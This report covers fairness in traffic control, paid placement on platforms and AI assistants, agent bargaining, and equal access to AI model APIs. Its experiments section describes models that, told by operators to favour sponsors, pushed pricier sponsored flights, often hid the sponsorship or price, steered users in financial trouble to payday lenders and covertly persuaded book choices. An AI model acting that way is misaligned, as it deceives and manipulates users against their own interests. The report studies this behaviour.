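Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, simulated two streams of driverless cars at a crossing without lights. They measured unfairness by counting the cars that crossed in a different position from the one in which they arrived, whether they had moved forward or back. In the heaviest traffic, when the controller began directing cars 80 metres from the junction, a penalty for such changes cut the count from 572 to 261. Total delay rose from 305 to 328 seconds, or about 8 percent, because the penalty discouraged reordering that lets cars cross in compact groups.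 That increase is small, averaging less than a twentieth of a second per car, because at least 572 cars crossed.

In *Fair and Safe*, Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted how many turns the controller gave each car to follow its planned path. They summarised the counts with Jain's index, which divides the square of the total number of turns by the number of cars times the sum of their squared turns. Equal turns score 1. If one of two cars gets three turns and the other gets one, the score is 16/20, or 0.8. In heavy traffic, the new controller scored about 0.95 and an all-way stop scored 0.84. The new controller also had lower delay, but almost any coordinated system should beat an all-way stop in heavy traffic, so the comparison can't establish that fairness adds no delay.

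The most practical of these designs, *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), works with ordinary traffic lights. It modifies SCOOT and SCATS, two systems that adjust lights to demand in hundreds of cities. Both tend to favour busy main roads, which can leave a few cars on a side road waiting for a long time. The modified version gives the main road less extra green time as waiting times on the side road add up, and it can cut short a green light that few cars are using. Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, and judged the results by four standards, including how equal the delays are and how long the worst one is. They report improvements on all four without a loss of efficiency, although elsewhere they say only that efficiency does not suffer too much.

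A good score on such measures doesn't rule out favouritism. A junction could score 0.95 on Jain's index while one delivery firm's vans received all the extra turns.

### Visitors, frequent travellers and cheats

Credits work because people expect to come back. A visitor who receives the usual starting credits has no reason to save them and can outbid the locals for a day, while a visitor who receives none always goes last. In *CARMA*, people outside the scheme use the ordinary lane. A junction has no such lane, so a credit scheme there would have to guarantee people outside it a maximum wait.

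It is also hard to set a fair allowance for people who travel a lot. If everyone receives the same credits each day, someone who drives once a week can save up and win nearly every time, while a home carer with eight visits a day runs out by lunchtime. If the operator hands out credits per trip instead, people earn more by driving more. Elokda and colleagues found an extreme case in which commuters who travelled before the rush, when nobody else wanted the lane, collected almost all the credits. They solved this by giving no more credits to anyone who already held three times the average. The 2025 proposal would also let an authority give some users, such as emergency carers, a larger share. This is sensible, but it requires the authority to decide whose travel matters more.

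With credits, people also weigh each trip only against their own other trips, so a worker who loses pay for every late arrival gets no more priority overall than someone whose most urgent trip is to a tennis lesson.

Anyone who can open a second account gets a second share of the credits. Elokda and colleagues note that when Chinese cities restricted driving by number plate, wealthy drivers bought extra cars. Accounts would therefore have to belong to verified people, which would reduce privacy somewhat. If accounts belonged to vehicles, a robotaxi company could earn credits on its cheap rides and spend them on its expensive ones, which would amount to selling priority for money.

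Illicit trade in credits is easiest when winners pay losers directly. Two drivers could meet at an empty junction, where one bids all their credits and the other bids nothing, then pays for the credits in cash. Sharing the payments among all users largely prevents this, because the buyer would receive only a tiny part of the credits. People could still rent out whole accounts, and if many did, the rich would get priority again.

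Nobody needs to police false claims of urgency in a karma economy, because claimants use up credits by making them. Under priority by need, a claimant loses nothing by making a false claim unless someone detects it, so the authority should keep the categories of need few and easy to check.

### Which schemes avoid undue preference

Serving users in order of arrival, the old common-law rule for railway freight, most clearly complies with the ban on undue preference. Exceptions for ambulances and buses also comply because they rest on real differences that an authority can define in advance. A lottery probably complies too, since everyone has the same chance.

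A karma economy is a harder case. On a strict reading of the equal-treatment duty, having more credits gives one of two identical cars no better claim to go first than having more money would. But one user has given way more often when both had the same opportunity to do so, and that difference seems relevant. In the model with a single shared resource and equal rights, each user also ends up with an equal share of the resource over time, which a money auction can't guarantee. This defence works only if the operator can't create credits for itself or its friends, and if people without accounts still get through in a reasonable time. No court seems to have considered the question.

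Lin and Jabari's market is closer to a published service tier. The same formula applies to everyone, but people with more money go first more often. A law that permits the open sale of priority would probably allow this market, but a strict ban on paid priority might prohibit it, even though the operator keeps none of the money.

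## May an online marketplace or AI assistant favour businesses that pay?

An online marketplace or AI assistant may usually favour businesses that pay, provided it tells the user. European law stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products but mostly lets them sell good positions to other companies, and neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a stricter rule written for AI assistants. However, disclosure may have little effect in a conversation. When researchers instructed language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to promote certain books, the models changed people's choices far more than a high position on the page did, and a "Sponsored" label made little difference.

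### What the European cases forbid

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, which lists prices from different shops. Google showed the service in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search results. Its ranking software demoted rival comparison services, and even the best-placed rival appeared on average on the fourth page. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, but said that a dominant company does not break competition law every time it favours its own service. Google's case was different partly because rivals depended on its search traffic and could not realistically replace it.

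The decision concerned only self-preferencing, and Google complied by letting rival shopping services bid against its own for paid places in the box. Google's shopping unit had to cover its bids from its own revenue, but rivals objected that its payments stayed within the group.

Amazon's case was closer to paid placement. When several sellers offer the same kettle, Amazon picks one of them for the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button, and most sales go to that seller. The Commission suspected that Amazon favoured its own offers and those of sellers who paid it to store and deliver their goods. In December 2022 Amazon settled by promising to judge all sellers' offers by the same criteria, and to show a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. A seller should no longer get the Buy Box just by buying Amazon's delivery service. The promises do not cover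 the sponsored listings that Amazon sells in its search results.

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act made the ban on self-preferencing a general rule for gatekeepers, so the Commission no longer has to prove harm to competition in each case. The rule covers ranking, as well as crawling and indexing, which are how software finds and catalogues pages. Gatekeepers may still sell placement on fair and open terms. In March 2025 the Commission told Google its preliminary view that Google Search still favoured the company's own services, including shopping and hotel booking.

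American law has no equivalent of Article 6(5) and relies mainly on disclosure. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, point out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. In 2023 the FTC and 17 states challenged paid placement itself, accusing Amazon of filling its search results with irrelevant advertisements, which its own staff called "defects", and of leaving sellers little choice but to buy advertising.

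### How payment can enter an answer

If a user asks an assistant for a kettle under $50, the operator could show a labelled advertisement below the answer without changing the answer. It could also charge the shop a fee on each purchase, as OpenAI did when it launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025. OpenAI promised that the fee would not influence which products appeared. But when several shops sold the same product, their order depended partly on whether they had enabled the checkout. Although this may well have been for the user's convenience, a shop that paid no fee could be listed below an otherwise equal shop that paid one.

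An operator could also send every shopping request to one partner's tool, so that only that partner's kettles appear. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, warns that commercial partnerships could guide such choices once users leave them to an assistant.

The least visible way to favour businesses that pay would be to train the model on which of its answers earned the most money. A regulator would then find no contract or instruction to favour anyone, because none would be needed. No major company is known to do this.

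### What the companies do in 2026

OpenAI has published the most about its advertising. In January 2026 it promised, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, that advertisements would be labelled, kept separate from answers and have no influence on them. In February it began showing advertisements to American adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have none.

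OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks advertisements by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. The company keeps advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. Users on the free plan can turn advertisements off, but then get fewer free messages a day.

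OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. By August, advertisers could pay for views or clicks and could also have their campaigns optimised for results such as sales, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October advertising was open in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it.

The journalist John Battelle doubts that the early restraint will last. His *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) called the first format "harmless enough" but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and ways of selling. OpenAI added a format in October, when its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced larger visual advertisements. The January announcement also raised the prospect of letting users question an advertisement before buying, which would bring the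 sponsor into the conversation. None of this is evidence that payment has changed ChatGPT's answers, although outsiders cannot easily check.

Google extended advertising to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of advertisements and paid product placement.

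### Experiments with sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues had 23 language models book flights. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user writes anything, to ask each model to prioritise certain airlines, but did not insist. Each model had two comparable flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

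In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Most models still brought up the sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time and the price about 21 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a law against lying in advertisements would not have prohibited any of this.

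Telling the models to consider only the customer's interest helped with most of them, but GPT-5.1 still often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90 percent of trials. Operators therefore can't rely on this instruction to make models from late 2025 put the customer first, though newer models may behave differently.

A polite request in the system prompt was enough to make most of the models favour sponsors, so an operator would have to do very little. The results are not evidence that any real assistant sells its recommendations, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves.

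Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time, but only 1.0 percent of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the same request reduced the rate from 53 percent to zero. Asking for a table takes little effort, but it protects only users who suspect they need to ask.

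In another test, the models had a system prompt with instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, and the user described money troubles. The two OpenAI models named a payday lender or payday loans in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve this problem, and would rely on safety training instead.

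### Whether a label is enough

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models. The last column of the table measures how well people spotted the promotion, as the average share of the books they named as promoted that really were. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

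| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

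People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Putting sponsored books first in the chat hardly changed what people chose, whereas the model's own words nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them, compared with search. Article 6(5) regulates ranking, but an assistant could list kettles in a neutral order and still take payment to describe one of them more favourably.

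The labels and warning reduced the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true effect could range from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. Labels may therefore help, but they are unlikely to undo most of the persuasion.

More reassuringly, when participants could swap their book for a dollar, those whom the model had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. Even after Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were selected at random and cost participants nothing, so the model was not pushing them towards anything worse or more expensive, as a real sponsor might.

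European law already requires more than labels on advertisements. *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the Act's transparency rules for individual advertisements, its public archives of advertisements on very large platforms, and its bans on targeting that is based on sensitive data or aimed at children. A sponsored box under an AI assistant's answer is easy to archive in this way, but it is much harder to archive a paragraph that a model writes for one user and that describes one kettle slightly more favourably than another. The Act's rules for online platforms also apply to services that spread information to the public, and it is not clear that a private reply does this.

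Separating payment from answers therefore looks like a better rule than labelling alone. If the program that writes the answer has no data on who has paid, it cannot favour businesses for paying. OpenAI currently promises roughly this. A regulator could make that promise binding and extend it to training data, preferred tools and fees.

### Loyalty to the user and equal treatment of sellers

People who want a neutral assistant may be asking for either of two duties, and an assistant can meet one while breaking the other. A duty of loyalty would require the assistant to act in its user's interest, and the carrier's duty would require it to treat similarly situated sellers alike.

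Suppose an operator publishes a price list under which any kettle maker can pay $2 to have its kettle recommended first. Every maker has the same offer, so under the carrier's test this is close to an ordinary service tier. But the user wanted advice about kettles, and the operator recommended one because its maker paid. Now suppose one maker pays $10 per kettle under a private contract, and the operator passes the full amount on to the user as a discount. The user saves $10, but a rival with an equally good kettle had no chance to match the offer.

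An assistant's duty to be loyal to its user can conflict with its duty to treat businesses equally, even when nobody pays. A loyal assistant will prefer a kettle with 4,000 good reviews to a similar one from a new company with none, because the new one is a bigger risk. If every assistant does this, the new company may never get its first review. A regulator could require assistants to give newcomers an occasional chance, but some users would end up with bad kettles.

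When a system gives advice, loyalty to the user should probably come first, because the user has handed over the choice and often can't see the alternatives. The carrier's duty of equal treatment could then cover what loyalty leaves open. For instance, sellers could have the same technical means of submitting their products, and the operator could be barred from selling the top place when two offers are equally good for the user.

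Courts are reluctant to impose a duty of loyalty on a business that is also selling something. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers while taking commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers had no fiduciary duty, the strict legal duty to act only in another person's interest, because they were plainly trying to sell cars. One customer still recovered his dealer's commission, partly because it was 55 percent of the total charge for his credit and nobody had told him about it. A company that offers an AI assistant may have greater responsibility than a car dealer if it invites users to rely on the assistant's answers. OpenAI does this by telling users that ChatGPT's answers are "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising".

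### Advertising as a way to pay for free access

OpenAI argues that advertising lets more people use good AI for free or with fewer limits. People who can't afford a subscription would lose most if the free service became worse. Advertising has long paid for search engines and newspapers, and it can also help small companies reach customers who have never heard of them.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. That was still modest, at about a dollar a year for each weekly user. The figure must be higher for users who see advertisements, because subscribers to the more expensive plans see none and the company was still introducing advertising in new markets.

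This argument supports advertisements beside an answer much better than it supports letting businesses pay to influence the answer itself. In the flight experiments, a user who followed the sponsored recommendation might have paid $1,350 instead of $600. The extra $750 would cover nearly eight years of the Go plan, and most of it would go to the airline, not the assistant's provider.

An operator that charges to remove advertisements also has a reason to make the free plan worse, just as Dupuit thought railways had a reason to leave the roofs off third-class carriages. Giving free users fewer messages if they turn off advertisements is a small example of how this could develop. Competition between assistants should limit it as long as people can easily switch.

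### Arcep's case for an open internet beyond the network

Arcep published its report in January 2026 to mark ten years of Europe's net neutrality regulation. It had interviewed about fifty experts and tested several AI services with PEReN, a government technical centre. The regulator argues that an assistant now stands between people and the internet, as a broadband provider does, but also chooses what they see. The assistant gives a single answer based on a few sources, instead of a search engine's page of links, and why it selects those sources is largely hidden.

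Arcep's *Generative AI*, the press release for the report, lists six recommendations:

- Reaffirm the open internet in European and international rules on AI, and keep studying how AI affects it.
- Develop open protocols through which AI services connect to websites and other services.
- Create fair conditions for using, paying for and promoting other people's content.
- Use existing European laws, including the Digital Markets Act, against lock-in, concentration and discrimination.
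- Support AI services that outsiders can audit and whose sources users can trace.
- Give users better information, settings and training.

Most of these are goals more than rules. The closest thing to a carrier's duty concerns the press. French law requires digital newsstands, which distribute many publishers' titles, to accept requests from publishers of political and general news on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Arcep suggests that a similar arrangement could apply to AI services. But a newsstand can add a title without removing another, while an answer with room for four sources can't include forty newspapers. It would be workable to require an assistant to include every publisher in the pool it draws from, but not to require it to quote them all.

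The Digital Markets Act covers search engines and virtual assistants, but its obligations apply only to services that the European Commission has designated.

Arcep's chair, Laure de La Raudière, said in an April interview that the open internet principle "must apply to all intermediaries" (republished in Arcep, 2026). She left open how the law should put this into practice. The principle is easier to defend for access than for content, because an assistant that treated all information equally would be useless. In the United States, a rule about content would also face free-speech objections.

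### When one side has a better agent

An assistant that acts only in its user's interest can still bargain badly. If companies sell better agents at higher prices, people may get worse deals because they bought cheaper ones.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran among 69 of its staff in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. In two of the four runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

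For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was small, the participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and Anthropic sells both models, so the exact amounts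 may not apply elsewhere.

A more expensive model does not always earn more in negotiations. In one set of simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2. However, the comparison excludes deals in which either side accepted a loss, and a weak agent may do the most damage in those deals.

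*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less and tended to accept any price within the budget. A user who sets a $500 limit may therefore pay more for the same item than one who sets a $300 limit.

Selling better agents at a published price is a form of tiered service, somewhat like selling priority in a queue. If the buyer and seller both upgrade to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 nearly cancel out, and both have paid for the better model. The comparison is not exact, because better agents may also find deals that weaker ones miss. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, although Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals.

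Treating every agent alike would not narrow this gap. The marketplace could address it more directly by showing both sides recent sale prices for similar items, which would make it harder to overcharge the person with the weaker agent.

### Must a marketplace admit other companies' agents?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon wanted to keep the assistant out, and the dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

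The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal law against hacking. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and the shopper accesses the site, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or a similar Californian one.

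Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims.

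The ruling took away one of Amazon's legal options, but Amazon can still set conditions for using its site through its terms of service. That falls far short of a duty to serve everyone. The ruling also depends on how Comet is built, and a court might rule differently on an assistant that opened Amazon's pages from its maker's own servers.

Amazon has understandable reasons to be careful about software that can log in and spend a customer's money. It also has a commercial reason to keep such software out, because a shopper's agent can skip the sponsored listings that Amazon sells. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the appeals judges' warning that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

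A carrier's duty would still let Amazon refuse agents that did not identify themselves, pass a security test and limit how many pages they request, as long as it applied the same conditions to every agent. The duty would matter most if Amazon admitted one company's agent and refused a similar one, as the Delaware telephone company did when it served Western Union but not Western Union's competitor.

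Amazon's Buy for Me feature, launched in 2025, uses AI to buy products for Amazon customers from other retailers' websites. Some of those retailers have complained that Amazon listed their products without asking.

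## Should companies that sell access to AI models have to treat customers alike?

Companies that sell access to the most capable AI models should probably have to treat similar customers alike, as long as they can still sell faster service at published prices and turn away dangerous customers. This duty would change ordinary sales little, because the largest companies already publish price lists. It would matter most when a customer competes with the model company or is about to join a competitor. The most detailed American proposal, a draft bill from January 2026, has a sensible general rule but several drafting errors. The bill would also not help developers if a company kept its best model to itself.

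### How a developer depends on someone else's model

Suppose a startup sells software that checks contracts for lawyers. When a lawyer uploads a contract, the software sends the text to a model company through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model runs on the model company's computers and returns comments on the contract. The startup pays for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The startup usually can't run a copy of the model elsewhere, because the model company keeps the weights (the numbers that determine the model's answers) secret.

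The model company could charge this startup more than a competing startup, answer it more slowly, accept fewer of its requests, withhold the newest version or refuse to serve it at all.

Limits on use get less attention than prices but can matter more to a new business. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out three standard tiers, with monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. Anthropic assigns customers to tiers automatically, based on usage history and account standing. On the lowest tier, a company can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 tokens a minute and receive up to 100,000. That costs $8 a minute at list prices, so a startup using the model at that rate would reach its monthly cap in about an hour. It would then have to wait for the next month or persuade Anthropic to raise the cap. Anthropic's stated reasons, fraud prevention and fair distribution, are good ones, and every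 newcomer faces the same rule, but the rule favours established companies.

### Faster and cheaper tiers in late 2026

The main model companies sell the same model at several speeds. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, first for text sent to the model and then for text it writes. The dollar prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Google's *Priority inference* gives only percentages.

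| Company | Slower | Standard | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 (Fast), $24 / $120 (Ultrafast) |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| Google (Gemini models) | 50% less | Full price | 75–100% more |

The slower tiers suit work that can wait, such as sorting a million old documents. Google may take up to 24 hours to finish these jobs, so it can run them when its chips would otherwise be idle. The discount has much the same basis as the telegraph companies' lower night rates, and it shortens the queue at busy times.

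Google's Priority tier lets customers pay to have their requests handled ahead of standard ones. By default, customers can use only 30 percent of their normal rate limit for priority requests. Any requests beyond that get standard service at the standard price, and each reply shows which tier handled the request.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes fast mode as the same model in a configuration that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. Companies usually get this speed by running fewer requests at once on each chip, so a fast answer uses more computing. That gives the higher price a basis in cost, although outsiders can't tell whether double is the right amount.

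Most of these are ordinary service tiers with a published price that anyone may pay. Some offers are less open. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes Ultrafast as available to organisations "with Ultrafast access", and Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the company no longer sells its older Priority Tier, whose requests go ahead of all others, but honours existing commitments. A new customer therefore can't buy the priority that a competitor with an earlier commitment still has. These commitments last a year at most and don't cover several of the newer models.

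### What happened to Windsurf

Windsurf made an editor in which AI models write and change code. Customers could choose among several companies' models, and Windsurf recommended Anthropic's. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, news outlets reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

About a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut off nearly all direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The American Bazaar quoted Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, as saying that Windsurf "wanted to pay them for the full capacity". By Windsurf's own account, in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it could get some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough. It therefore stopped supplying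 these models to free users, who could still use them by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, and temporarily cut the price of a competing Google model by a quarter.

Anthropic gave two reasons, limited computing capacity and the expected sale to OpenAI. A spokesperson said it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, also mentioned capacity, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that the sale was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said.

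A real shortage of capacity would justify slower service or lower limits for everybody, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off one paying customer. Similarly, a railway short of wagons at harvest could not send them all to one mill. Users who connected their own accounts also kept sending requests to Anthropic, so the cutoff freed less capacity than it might seem.

The planned sale to OpenAI, which never went through, is a better reason, because a competing laboratory that owned Windsurf could have collected Claude's answers in bulk and learned from them. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew. A contract could also have banned such use and let Anthropic end access if the sale went through.

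Critics suspect that Anthropic had another motive for the cut-off, which is the main case study in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research centre. The report points out that Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, and so had an additional reason to hold back a competitor.

Later events suggest that this motive mattered less than the link with OpenAI. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, within days of that sale, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Cognition also competed with Claude Code but didn't belong to OpenAI. Anthropic may also have had more capacity by then.

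The motive may not matter much to other developers. A supplier had withdrawn an important product in under a week because of a takeover that hadn't happened. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. That is easier to defend, since xAI already made competing models.

### Are leading models a natural monopoly?

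A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. A single company that sells 100 billion answers spends an average of two cents per answer. If two companies each train such a model and split those sales, they spend an average of three cents.

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards this condition. Training was expensive (more than $100 million for GPT-4, by one estimate), but each extra answer cost little. One model can also serve many industries, and newcomers struggle to obtain enough data, chips and skilled staff. They concluded that regulators might have to treat the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, with equal access rights for users. They expected strong competition among less capable models and saw much less need for competition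 policy there.

The argument has held up only in part. Several companies still sell leading models, although Vipra and Korinek did allow for a small group of producers instead of one. Answers also cost more to supply than the theory assumes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that Anthropic struggled with capacity for months before it raised its limits. If every extra answer needs scarce chips, larger companies have less of a cost advantage. But scarcity also means that companies must decide more often whom to serve first, and an equal-treatment duty is most useful when they make those decisions.

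Vipra and Korinek also doubted that model companies could easily displace all their customers, because a hospital or a shoe manufacturer has data that the model company lacks. Makers of coding tools are less protected, because programmers' requests and much of their code pass through the model company's servers.

Ramzanali and Rajan also draw on the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who warned in 2024 that concentration could lead to "extractive prices", worse service, self-preferencing and less innovation by companies that build on models. Narechania and Sitaraman would use a wider set of tools from network and utility regulation, including structural separation, which keeps a company out of businesses that depend on its network. The 1906 ban on railways carrying most of their own goods was one such rule.

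### The draft bill, clause by clause

The bill that Ramzanali and Rajan attached to their report begins by banning providers from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between similarly situated customers, or giving anyone an undue preference. This general ban is based on section 202 of the 1934 Communications Act and covers prices, discounts, free trials, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions.

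The bill doesn't mention service tiers, but it is meant to allow them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that companies could sell different levels of service but could not discriminate among customers who buy the same level. Courts would probably read the bill this way, since the old cases let telegraph companies charge more for a different service. A company could therefore keep its fast mode, but it would need a good reason to offer an even faster one only to selected customers.

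**Affiliates.** The ban also covers favoring customers that the provider owns, has invested in or has a partnership with, and those that have invested in the provider. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not give Harvey faster answers than it gives the contract-checking startup that pays the same price.

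The clause is less clear about self-preferencing. Ramzanali and Rajan want to cover the provider's "own uses", but the bill refers to customers that the provider owns or operates. Claude Code is an Anthropic product, not a separate company that buys from Anthropic, so a court might decide it isn't a customer. A better draft would name the provider's own products.

A provider may not favour an affiliate when it allocates limited computing resources. This clause responds to a documented problem. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had pushed a startup down the queue for advanced chips to serve a model company that was its partner. Unlike the general ban, the clause has no exception for reasonable preferences. If it covers a provider's own products, OpenAI might break the law by keeping ChatGPT running normally during a shortage while its business customers waited.

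**Other banned practices.** The bill forbids fees for switching to another model or using several at once. It also bars a provider from using private business information from a customer's application to compete with that customer. This second ban would help coding companies in particular. Its wording refers to a "covered company", a term the bill never defines, and doesn't fit grammatically with the words that introduce it.

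Another provision bans bundling a model with any product that isn't needed to supply the model. It is aimed at companies that make customers take one product to get another. Read literally, it would also stop Google from including its model in an office software package that customers don't have to buy.

**Transparency.** Providers must publish their prices, discounts, and policies on refusing service and on who gets priority. Anthropic's negotiated discounts would become public, so a small customer could find out what a larger one pays. Competitors could also see the discounts and coordinate their prices, a known weakness of filed tariffs, so a regulator might do better to receive the contracts in confidence.

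**Exceptions.** Nothing in the bill requires a provider to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain sanctions and security lists, or to obstruct a warrant or other legal order. The third exception is misdrafted, because the same opening words make it mean that nothing requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity".

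Read literally, the exception only frees companies from a duty to guard against fraud, which the bill never imposed. Ramzanali and Rajan plainly meant to let companies refuse service to prevent fraud, but the wording doesn't do that. A court could still find such a refusal reasonable under the general ban, but the specific prohibitions apply even to reasonable conduct. For example, the exception would not protect a provider that gave scarce capacity to an affiliated security firm during a cyberattack. Stating that nothing in the bill *prohibits* reasonable measures against fraud, crime and security threats would fix this.

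The bill defines a foundation model as an AI component that uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The bill also sets no minimum size, so the same duties would apply to OpenAI and to two graduate students who sell a weather model. The European Union's Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by setting thresholds, and Vipra and Korinek's argument supports a duty only for the most capable models.

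Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is probably right if the reason was the expected sale to OpenAI, because news of a takeover doesn't change what it costs to answer a request. It is less certain if Anthropic could show a severe shortage or a real risk that OpenAI would learn from Claude's answers. The draft bill doesn't define "similarly situated", so whoever enforced it would have to decide what it means, and the bill leaves open who that would be.

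### Can customers simply switch?

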